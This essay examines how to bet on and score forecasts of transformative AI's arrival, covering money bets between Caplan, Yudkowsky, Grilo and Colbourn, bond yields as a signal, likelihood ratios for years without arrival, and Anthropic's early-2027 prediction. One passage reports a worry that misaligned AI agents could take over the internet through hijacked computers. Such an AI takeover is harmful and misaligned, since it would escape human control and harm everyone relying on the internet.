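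Suppose the pessimist receives A now and repays R after T years unless the world has ended, with both sums adjusted for inflation. If savings earn a real return of r a year, meaning a return above inflation, a debt of R costs R/(1 + r)ᵀ in today's money. With a probability p of doom, the pessimist expects to gain if

A > (1 − p) × R / (1 + r)ᵀ, or p > 1 − A(1 + r)ᵀ / R

In Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet, A is $100, R is $200 and T is 13 years. At a real return of zero, the break-even probability of doom is 50%. At 5%, $100 would grow to $189 over the 13 years, so the break-even probability is about 6%. At roughly 5.5%, the break-even probability is zero and the bet is an ordinary loan. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

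The threshold applies to Caplan too, except that he also has to allow for the risk of not being paid. If he could have earned 5% elsewhere, accepting the bet made sense only if he put the combined chance of doom and not being paid below 6%. If he could have earned nothing elsewhere, it made sense at any combined chance below 50%. An outsider who doesn't know what he could have earned elsewhere learns very little about his opinion of AI from his accepting the bet.

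Yudkowsky's acceptance is even harder to interpret. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted to use Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival, and he warned readers not to assume the bet reflected a strong view about the date. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from putting two prominent people on record. That was probably its main purpose, since only $100 was at stake.

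### The bet on the end of 2027

In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a larger bet with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and would bring a 90% chance of doom. Grilo had come to favour spending on animal welfare over work on extinction risk, and he wanted to raise money for animal welfare by betting with someone very worried about AI. Under the terms set out in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, then in January 2028 they must pay €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

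Grilo compared the bet with investing in shares at 5% a year above inflation. Over 3.67 years, shares would multiply his money by 1.20, while the promised payment would double it. He therefore needed to receive at least 60% of that payment on average, and he expected about 90%. He put the chance of human extinction at one in ten million a year, so nearly all of his margin covered the risk of default.

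*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Colbourn also bet with Caplan in 2026. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. Caplan describes these as the terms Yudkowsky accepted, but Colbourn's bet runs for a shorter period, so the same doubling makes it a much more expensive loan.

| Bet | Years to repayment | Real interest if repaid | Break-even doom at 0% return | Break-even doom at 5% return |
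|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% a year | 50% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 21% a year | 50% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | under 4 | at least 19% a year | 50% | about 40% |

Colbourn's acceptance therefore looks like much better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's. Colbourn said in the discussion below Grilo's post that he had about a 50% chance of never having to repay, which is above the 40% threshold. He also said he had made an exception on the deadline to reach an agreement, and would have been more comfortable with five years.

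The calculation assumes that he will pay if he loses. Only his reputation secures the debt, though he says he values that more than the sum involved. He looked into using his house as collateral for larger bets, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An escrow account would tie up the money and need a trustworthy holder. A contract on a cryptocurrency platform would require him to lock up far more than he owed, in case the collateral lost value.

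One commenter argued that a true pessimist would have no reason to keep the money for repayment, so nobody should accept such a bet in good faith. Colbourn answered that even someone who thinks doom very likely should care about keeping promises, and that sacrificing shared trust for short-term gain was how the world had got into this mess. Grilo answered that he expects AI risk to look much the same in 2027 as in 2024, which would give Colbourn no new reason to default. That reassures only someone who shares Grilo's expectation. If AI looks much more dangerous by December 2027, Colbourn will have better uses for €20,000 when the debt falls due.

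Another objection is that the bet can't help Colbourn unless he spends the money before he has to repay it. To be sure of repaying, he would have to set aside about €16,700 at the start, assuming a 5% real return. He could instead give €10,000 of that to PauseAI and keep the other €6,700, with no debt. PauseAI would receive the same amount, and he would be better off if the world survived, however likely he thinks doom is. The formula above misses this because it counts the repayment as a cost only if the world survives, but he can't spend the reserved money whether it survives or not.

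Colbourn replied that he would keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, since he sees about a 50% chance of having one. This doesn't answer the objection, because he could have donated from those savings and owed nothing. He also expects his investments, which include start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if the world survives. If they do, the bet beats donating from savings, but a critic in the same discussion observed that it is then a bet on high returns rather than on doom.

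Critics also told him to take out a loan. He said he couldn't borrow from a bank because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% a year and might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would owe about €16,700 on a €10,000 loan by January 2028, which is less than €20,000 plus inflation. However, he would have to put up collateral, which Grilo didn't ask for.

His other reasons are not financial. He thinks €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 could do far more good than €20,000 in 2028, and he said his major motivation was to show how seriously he took the danger. One commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a losing bet as a statement of belief when the real return is publicity, because onlookers can then learn less from bets in general. The bet is good evidence that Colbourn is sincere, since he risked a substantial sum, but poor evidence of his exact probability,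 because nobody knows how much he would have paid for the publicity alone.

Few people bet like this, and Caplan infers that pessimists about AI don't take their own view seriously. He has never met one who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. But someone who gives doom by 2030 a 30% chance still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt, and lenders want income or collateral. Failing to borrow therefore counts much more against a claim of near-certain doom than against a 30% forecast.

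### Stakes other than money

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected AI to arrive early, looked for a way to bet for something more useful to him than money. In *How can I bet on short timelines?* he gave about a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, meaning the time after which people like him could no longer do much about how AI turns out. Money would be useless to him from then on, even if he and the banking system survived, and if he needed cash sooner he could get a cheap loan. He was short of knowledge and help. He suggested a trade in which someone with longer timelines would spend five years acting as if his were correct, and then he would act as if theirs were.

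In late November, Kokotajlo (2020) offered three more definite versions in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* In the first, he would pay someone now for a promise to admit publicly that he had been right, and to give him a platform, if they later moved a long way towards his view. In the second, he would pay for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, with a coupon for another one later. In the third and most ambitious, the other person would spend a share of their working hours for five years on projects he chose, and he would do the same for them for the rest of his life.

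He saw problems with all of them. The person who promised to admit he was right would also judge whether he was, and would have a reason to say he wasn't. A paid conversation might not change anyone's mind, and the exchange of labour was probably too much to ask. One AI safety researcher who replied was open to the first two ideas and agreed with him about the third. Kokotajlo conceded to another reader that the promise matters only for people who would honour a bet but would not otherwise admit their mistake, and that there may not be many of them. Others found the trades hard to value and enforce.

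Someone also proposed that each person bet a percentage of their future wealth, so that the payout would grow with the economy. This would work for Ana if she expected to be rich and still wanted more. Kokotajlo turned it down because he cared about making the arrival of AI go well and hardly at all about his influence afterwards.

The paid conversation is the most useful of these ideas, because both sides hear each other's reasons years before anyone knows who is right. But it is a way to share evidence rather than a bet, because Kokotajlo would pay whether or not his forecast was right.

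### AI shares

An investor can also buy assets that should rise in price as other people come to expect powerful AI. Shares in chipmakers and AI companies are the obvious choice, and investors who bought them early have made a lot of money while they could still use it. *Betting on AI risk*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that people who expect to convince the public of AI's dangers should also expect market prices to reflect those dangers quickly, and that they could bet on crashes in particular industries, on volatility or on higher interest rates.

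Shares are an imprecise way to express a view about AI, though. The newsletter Slow Boring observes that, for an investor, people who fear AI and people who are thrilled by it make the same prediction, that the technology will be enormously powerful. The opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Share prices also don't distinguish transformative AI by 2030 from several decades of profitable but ordinary software.

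Explosive growth might even lower the price of the whole stock market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. The standard formula for this rate is r = ρ + σg, where ρ is impatience (including the risk of death), g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. If dividends also grow at g, a share is worth the next dividend divided by r − g. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, r − g is 1% and shares cost 100 times dividends at any growth rate. If σ is 2 instead, raising growth from 2% to 30% cuts the price from 33 times dividends to about 3. Shares in the companies that build AI could still do well if their profits grew much faster than the economy.

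### Interest rates as a forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the same formula to argue in January 2023 that bond investors did not expect transformative AI any time soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates, so real interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to bring wealth or extinction, which avoids the main difficulty with shares. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, certain growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%, compared with 3% for growth of 2%.

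To allow for uncertainty, they gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year by the late 2030s. They assumed that if it arrived, there would be a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. Their model produced a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%.

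They concluded that either short timelines or the market was wrong, and that investors could profit if it was the market. An investor could bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. A rise of three percentage points would cut the price of a fund holding bonds with a duration of 20 years by about 60%. The bet could pay off as soon as other investors changed their minds, before AI arrived. People could also borrow at the low market rate and spend the money now, an arrangement like Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet but with a bank in Caplan's place.

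Critics answered that the market would not correct itself, because money would be worth little after transformative AI arrived. In an ordinary market, a few well-informed investors can move a price because they profit when everyone else learns the truth. An investor who expects extinction in 2030 gains nothing from a bond trade that pays off that year, and so has to hope that ordinary savers panic earlier, say in 2028. No single investor can spend enough to change the world's supply of savings. One reader of the essay on stock prices added that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. If these critics are right, interest rates work like a poll of millions of savers, most of whom have never thought about the question. A reader of *AGI and the EMH*, the January 2023 essay, suspected that even bond traders had no probability of transformative AI in mind.

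Chow and colleagues partly anticipated this, arguing that an investor who refuses the trade must believe both that AI will take over almost overnight and that other investors will notice nothing beforehand. This is a fair reply to people who expect gradual progress, since they should also expect other investors to see it. It is weaker against someone who expects a sudden takeover, and it does not show that interest rates would rise years ahead.

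Rates can also stay low when savers expect explosive growth but fear missing out on it. Suppose each saver sees a 90% chance that their income will grow by 30% next year and a 10% chance that AI will cost them 70% of it. Their average expected growth is 20%, but they would value savings so highly in the bad case that, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the real interest rate would be about −1.5%. The 2023 academic version of the argument includes the caveats that greater uncertainty can lower rates, and that rates might not respond to growth if new products kept extra money valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

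In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. To test whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. After a correction for testing many bonds, the fall was significant in the window of 15 trading days either side of a release (p = 0.04) but not in the 30-day window (p = 0.13). The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier.

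So bond prices seem to respond to AI, which counts against the idea that traders ignore it, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless wealth, by about 0.1 percentage points. Most people would not expect news of faster progress to do either.

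Several economists have offered other explanations. AI may shift income to wealthy people, who save more of it, or it may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi credit the second explanation to Howard Kung and his co-authors, who also discuss the puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

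Low interest rates have so many possible explanations that they are weak evidence for long timelines. Betting on rates is also a poor way to reward people who expect short timelines. Someone who followed the 2023 advice and bet against bonds with a 20-year duration would have lost about 2% each time yields fell by 0.1 percentage points, and those falls came mainly around the releases that moved forecasts of general AI closer.

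## What each year without arrival shows, and who should get credit

Bond yields depend on too many other things to settle an argument about AI timelines. Checking each year whether transformative AI has arrived is a simpler test, though a slow one. A forecaster who spreads probability over many arrival dates gives each year a small chance, and each year that ends without transformative AI rules out some of those dates.

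### How much a quiet year counts

Let S(t) be the survival probability, which is the chance a forecaster gives that transformative AI will still not have arrived after t years. Someone who sees a 30% chance of arrival within five years has an S(5) of 0.7. If t years do pass without arrival, the likelihood ratio in favour of a longer timeline over a shorter one is

S_long(t) / S_short(t)

and an onlooker should multiply their odds between the two timelines by this number.

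Two hypothetical forecasters both think the risk of arrival is the same every year, but one has a median wait of 3 years and the other 20. With a constant yearly risk and a median of m years, S(t) is 0.5^(t/m), because the probability of no arrival halves every m years.

| Years without arrival | S(t), 3-year median | S(t), 20-year median | Ratio favouring the 20-year forecast | New confidence in it, starting from 50% |
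|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 97% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 71% | 7.1 | 88% |

It takes almost 12 years without arrival to favour the 20-year forecast over the 3-year forecast by 10 to 1. Arrival in the first year would be much stronger evidence than a year without it. The 3-year forecast gives first-year arrival a 21% chance and the 20-year forecast gives it 3.4%, so it would favour the 3-year forecast by about 6 to 1. One year without arrival is weak evidence because even the forecaster with short timelines thought AI would probably not arrive that year.

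Forecasters get faster feedback when they give early arrival a higher probability. If someone gives an 80% chance of arrival within three years, their S(3) is 0.2, and three years without arrival favour the 20-year forecast by 4.5 to 1 instead of 1.8 to 1. At 95% the ratio would be 18 to 1. The ratio can't exceed 1/S_short(t), because no rival's S(t) can exceed 1. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years can therefore lose by at most 1.11 to 1 in that time, even to someone who thinks AI will never arrive. Someone who says only that it "could" arrive within three years has given no S(3), so no outcome can count against them.

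Few forecasters think the risk is constant from year to year. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2031, when a new generation of data centres is running, may give almost no probability to 2027 or 2028, so those years can pass without counting against the forecast. A fair test needs the forecaster's S(t) for each year, but most people publish only a median.

The ratio also counts only the fact that AI has not arrived, though a year without arrival may bring much other evidence. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model that Lifland and colleagues use gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They now think AI is speeding up progress by that much. A rival who had given this a 20% chance would gain at least 5 to 1 on that model from this single report. In our example, the 20-year forecast would need eight years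 without arrival to gain as much.

### The score so far

A logarithmic score for a forecast spread over dates is the logarithm of the probability on the year when AI actually arrives. Nobody knows that year yet, but the score splits into a part that is already fixed and a part that isn't. If three years have passed and AI arrives in some later year T,

ln P(T) = ln S(3) + ln P(T, given no arrival in the first three years)

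The last term can't be above zero, so ln S(3) is the best final score still possible. A forecaster who put half of their probability on the years that have already passed can score at most ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference between two forecasters' best possible scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the table above.

| Forecast | Cap after three quiet years | Final score if AI arrives in year 4 | Final score if AI arrives in year 15 |
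|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year median | −0.69 | −2.27 | −4.81 |
| 20-year median | −0.10 | −3.48 | −3.86 |

The cap is provisional, and a forecaster with a lower cap may still win. In this example, the 3-year forecast has the lower cap from the first year onwards, but it finishes ahead if AI arrives at any time in the first ten years. Caps are therefore most useful for showing how much a forecaster has already lost, and they should not be used to judge who is winning.

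Scoring forecasts each year also addresses the familiar complaint that AGI is always a few years away. Suppose someone says every January that there is a 50% chance of AGI that year. After three years without AGI, they have assigned a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, to what happened, while the 20-year forecast assigned it about seven times as much. Replacing the forecast each January doesn't erase this loss if someone keeps the old forecasts and scores each for the year it was in force.

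### Why most forecasts should be broad

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of asking whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow range has to believe that almost none of these peers sees the matter more clearly than they do. Even the supposed champions of short and long timelines hold wide ranges. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil published distributions for the automation of remote work that overlapped a great deal, despite having very different medians.

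In his later forecast for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo put the most likely year at 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. If 2028 passed without such AI, the evidence would favor a rival forecaster over him by a factor of at most 1.37, even if the rival had thought arrival by then impossible. But a listener who remembered only "2028" would call him wrong. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining. He expects this to happen in 2027 to the scenario *AI 2027*, which many outlets reported as a sharp prediction, though its authors meant it as an illustration.

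Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He therefore gives it a 10% chance within three years, which is the forecast above that can lose by no more than 1.11 to 1 if it doesn't arrive in that time. His advice may well be right for someone who has to plan, but it makes a forecaster very hard to test. It also makes weak forecasters hard to spot, because someone who has given the question little thought may publish the same wide curve as someone who has thought carefully, and their scores ten years later will then be identical.

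Ord reasonably answers that forecasts are meant to guide decisions. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk, even though the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival than the probabilities alone suggest, because they would be least ready then. He wants other people to start slow projects, such as new research fields, that will be useful only if there is enough time. None of this requires anyone to learn soon which forecaster was best. But a government choosing whose probability distribution to use does need to know, and a distribution's breadth doesn't help it choose.

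### Luck, catastrophe and changes of mind

If AI arrives in 2029, somebody will have predicted 2029. Suppose that 50 people each name a year, and that 49 of them are guessing with a 5% chance of being right, while one has a method that is right half the time. A correct answer raises the chance that a given person is the one with the method from 2% to 17%. The winner is still probably a guesser, and it would be surprising if none of the 49 guessers were right. A winner who also predicted how AI would get there deserves more credit, since a guesser is unlikely to get both the date and several intermediate steps right.

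People who predict catastrophe have the opposite problem, because their public record can only get worse. If one person gives human extinction by 2030 a 50% chance and another gives it no chance, survival will favor the second forecast by 2 to 1, while extinction will leave nobody to credit the first. People who dismiss the danger will have a perfect record whenever anyone is alive to check it. That record is some evidence for their view, since survival is more likely if they are right, but it can never include the cases that would have counted against them.

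Forecasters can instead be asked to predict events that people would survive, so that someone is left to check the result. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came close to making such a prediction when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) described his worry that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This gives a date, but it is about what agents "could be capable of" and has no probability, so a 2027 without such a takeover would be little evidence that he was wrong.

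Changing a forecast date is not in itself a fault. A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly risk and a 3-year median will say "three more years" until AI arrives, without contradicting the original forecast. Someone undecided between the 3-year and 20-year forecasts should push their date back by more than a year for each year that passes without AI. They start with a median wait of 6.8 years. After three years without AI, they trust the 20-year forecast more and their median wait is 9.6 years, so their date is almost six years later than the one they first gave.

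Forecasters should lose credit for revisions that other people could have predicted. If a forecaster expects that next month they will raise their probability of AGI before 2030, they should raise it today. An honest record usually shows movement in both directions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) remind readers in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had promised such movement. A long run of corrections in one direction suggests that each correction was too small.

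In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, and she put an 80% chance on the figure being less than 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By March a new one had reached roughly 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative with ten months of the year left. She was unusually open about the error and deserves credit for not waiting until the end of the year to admit it. Because she has underestimated progress more than once, she and her readers have a reason to expect faster progress than her next estimate implies.

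Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did the same in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had thought there were decent arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI managing eight-hour tasks by August. That hadn't happened, and progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, so he lowered his expectations.

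The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed by late revisions. After many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they were repairing an earlier failure to update, and that AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He adds that past failures matter less than what happens next. That is good advice for deciding what to do about AI but less helpful for deciding whom to believe, because how long a person took to notice the last change is some evidence of how long they will take to notice the next.

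### The argument over Cotra's long timelines

In 2020 Cotra published a report that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using biological comparisons that ranged from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to that of all of evolution, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Yudkowsky replied that the premises were plainly false and that nobody knew the date, but that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. As forecasts grew shorter, he and others came to treat the report as a serious failure, and some now think the people who believed it were foolish.

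Several prominent people and organisations have named 2027. Cotra's defenders argue that if this proves much too early, she should get credit for resisting it as well as blame for being late. They also dispute that Yudkowsky only said he didn't know. His bet with Caplan and his other public remarks suggest a median of about 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity. One defender argues that if such AI comes after 2037, his implied forecast will have done worse than her explicit one.

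The 2037 figure depends on the shape of each forecast's probability distribution, which neither side has stated. Suppose that, starting from 2021, one forecast has a median of 2029 and the other 2050, or waits of 8 and 29 years. If both assume a constant yearly risk, arrival at any time before the early 2040s favours the earlier forecast. If both are instead bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale of waiting time, the dividing line is the square root of 8 × 29, or about 15 years, which gives 2036. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they favour different forecasts if AI arrives in 2039. With constant risk, even arrival in 2027 would favour the earlier forecast by only about 2.5 to 1.

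Much of the dispute is about the reasoning, which the arrival date can't settle. A report may use a poor basis for comparison and still land near the right year, or use a sensible one and miss. Readers could already judge in 2021 whether Yudkowsky's objection to comparing the training of an AI with the evolution of all life was sound. He can claim credit for that argument, but he has a weaker claim to credit for a forecast because he didn't give one that anyone could score. Another participant suggested a better reply for a critic asked in which direction the report's date is wrong: predict that if AGI does come late, it won't be for the reasons in the report.

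Cotra's views have changed a lot since 2020. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that naively extrapolating current trends leads to superintelligence within a year. This counts against her 2020 median, but it also suggests that her present views owe little to the 2020 report, so her recent record is the main evidence for how far to trust them.

### What losing a bet, or refusing one, should mean

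Some people in the effective altruism movement, where short timelines are common, think that if AGI doesn't arrive when forecasters predicted, the forecasters should admit they were wrong, the movement should find out why it believed them, and people should stop listening to those who are repeatedly wrong. Others reply that this makes sense only for very confident claims. Someone might hold the alarming view that there is a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years, while also giving a 20% chance that it takes more than 60. Sixty years without AGI would count against that view by at most 5 to 1.

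A similar dispute concerns a bet on whether the AI investment boom will collapse. One sceptic hoped that losing the bet would lead believers in near-term AGI to re-examine their assumptions. A critic doubted this because the disagreement was really about how to reason about unprecedented events, which one market crash can't resolve. If believers had given a crash a 15% chance and sceptics 50%, a crash would favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of 3.3 to 1. That would justify rereading the arguments, as the sceptic hoped, but it is far too weak a reason to abandon a worldview. A crash wouldn't count against a believer who had always expected one on the way to AGI, but that believer should say so beforehand.

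Willingness to bet is weaker evidence than it looks. Where public bets bring attention and status, people may accept them for those reasons, as Yudkowsky and Colbourn partly did. A bet kept private until it resolves would be more convincing, and a long run of profits in an anonymous market would be more convincing still. Taking a large personal risk is ambiguous evidence too. One believer in short timelines pointed out that he had left a good job for a cryptocurrency start-up when he thought cryptocurrency had less than a 20% chance of booming. Leaving a job over AI therefore needn't mean that someone thinks AGI is likely.

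Refusing to bet can be equally misleading. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 0.05% chance within ten years, which makes the fair odds 1,999 to 1. If there is also a 2% chance that the judge will wrongly announce that AGI has arrived, the sceptic should refuse to offer odds longer than about 48 to 1. Onlookers may think the sceptic is bluffing, when the refusal is mostly due to a reasonable fear of a bad ruling. Still, a person who turns down every bet, including small ones with careful rules and generous odds, gives others some reason to doubt the stated probability.

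### Anthropic's early-2027 prediction

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In an earlier essay, Amodei had also described millions of copies working on their own for days or weeks at 10 to 100 times human speed. His confidence in the timing varied. In January 2025 he called 2026–2027 the most likely time for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. A month later he said "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030.

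In November 2025, Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction checkable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He reasoned that, with little or no human help, powerful AI should be able to carry out AI research, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies in most fields, and do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. He took Anthropic's "we expect" to mean a probability of about 50%, and his own estimate was 6%.

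With those numbers, a failure would favour Greenblatt by 0.94/0.50, or 1.9 to 1, while a success would favour Anthropic by more than 8 to 1. Greenblatt agrees that a miss on its own shouldn't change anyone's views very much, though he thinks it very important that those who made the prediction admit the miss and change their minds. A miss would count much more heavily against Amodei's "almost certainly" by 2030. If that means 95%, reaching 2031 without powerful AI would favour a forecast with a 20-year median by about 16 to 1.

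To avoid waiting until July 2027, Greenblatt worked out what should happen before then by compressing the remaining events of the *AI 2027* scenario into 60% of the time. On this schedule, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. AI would automate research engineering by December and AI research as a whole by February 2027, and powerful AI would arrive in March. These were his guesses at what Anthropic ought to expect, and Anthropic never adopted them.

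As of early December 2026 the prediction is still open, and nobody at Anthropic has announced that powerful AI is here. The company's statements have become looser. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) calls powerful AI likely if scaling trends continue "for only a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (IT之家, 2026), says that Tao Lin, who works on safety at Anthropic, expects AI to equal top experts in almost every field by the end of 2027. In his newsletter *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) thinks it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", which can't be refuted by waiting until a particular date.

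The pace of progress, though, has been closer to Greenblatt's reconstruction than to his own expectations. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had deep access to Anthropic for its November assessment. It estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, reasons that to double overall progress, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two, because progress also depends on computing power. She roughly estimates a factor of 10, and Anthropic's staff informally report 12. Greenblatt had expected AI to make research engineers about twice as fast by early 2027.

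Powerful AI might arrive in the autumn of 2027. Greenblatt would then have won the yes-or-no question about the July deadline, but Anthropic would have had the better idea of how fast AI was progressing. Anyone who gave out credit by the deadline alone would learn the wrong lesson. Current forecasts make such a near miss plausible. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and Mowshowitz puts even the narrower milestone of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These figures are uncertain and don't measure exactly the same thing.

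Judging the result may also be hard. Greenblatt proposed checking his schedule by halving the task lengths that METR measures. But METR's range for the leading model in early 2026 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Half of that is about 2.7 to 33 hours, or up to four working days, which is too wide a range to show whether AI had reached his March milestone of one day. Measurement has become harder since. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that they are "getting harder to measure". Outsiders must therefore rely on what the company lets them see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

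Anthropic can influence the outcome as well as the evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has moved the start of training for that model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. As a result, the public may not see what the best systems can do by July.

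If the prediction fails, its defenders will be able to put some of the blame on the slowdown, with reason. Anthropic's 2025 prediction made no exception for slowing down, but it would be perverse to mark down a company's forecast because the company was cautious. A fair allowance is the length of the delay. A six-week delay would move Greenblatt's deadline from the start of July to the middle of August 2027, but it could not excuse a miss of two years. If governments impose longer limits, the allowance becomes a matter of opinion, unless Anthropic publishes beforehand the date it would expect without them.

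## Grading the predictions that come due first

Greenblatt had to guess what Anthropic should expect on the way to powerful AI, because the company had published only a final date. Forecasters who publish their own milestones can get feedback within months, when the first ones come due. Anyone can check those milestones, and the forecaster can then adjust the later dates.

### A bet on seven milestones

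In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven things would happen by a deadline.

Four of the seven milestones were test results. AI would have to score above 80% in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS. It would also have to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The fifth milestone was a training run that used 10³⁰ calculations or would cost $1 billion at cloud prices. The last two were a robot that washes dishes and puts them away almost as fast as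 a person, and a Tesla that drives itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds with a deadline of January 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their favour with a deadline of January 2030. One person took the first bet, staking $500 against their $500, and another took the second, staking $1,500 against their $500. Critics noticed that the bet was only worth taking for someone who saw at least a 50% chance that two or more milestones would be met by 2026, or a 75% chance by 2030. The original post had claimed only a 30% chance of something more extreme, so its supporters could decline the bet without contradicting themselves.

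Later that year Google reported a large jump on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many were routine. He also learned that the previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a small, outdated model. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023. Neither bet had strictly resolved by March. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but nobody had shown that it passed 80% in all 57 subjects. One of the winners accepted the early payment on condition that they could reverse it if progress was slower than expected.

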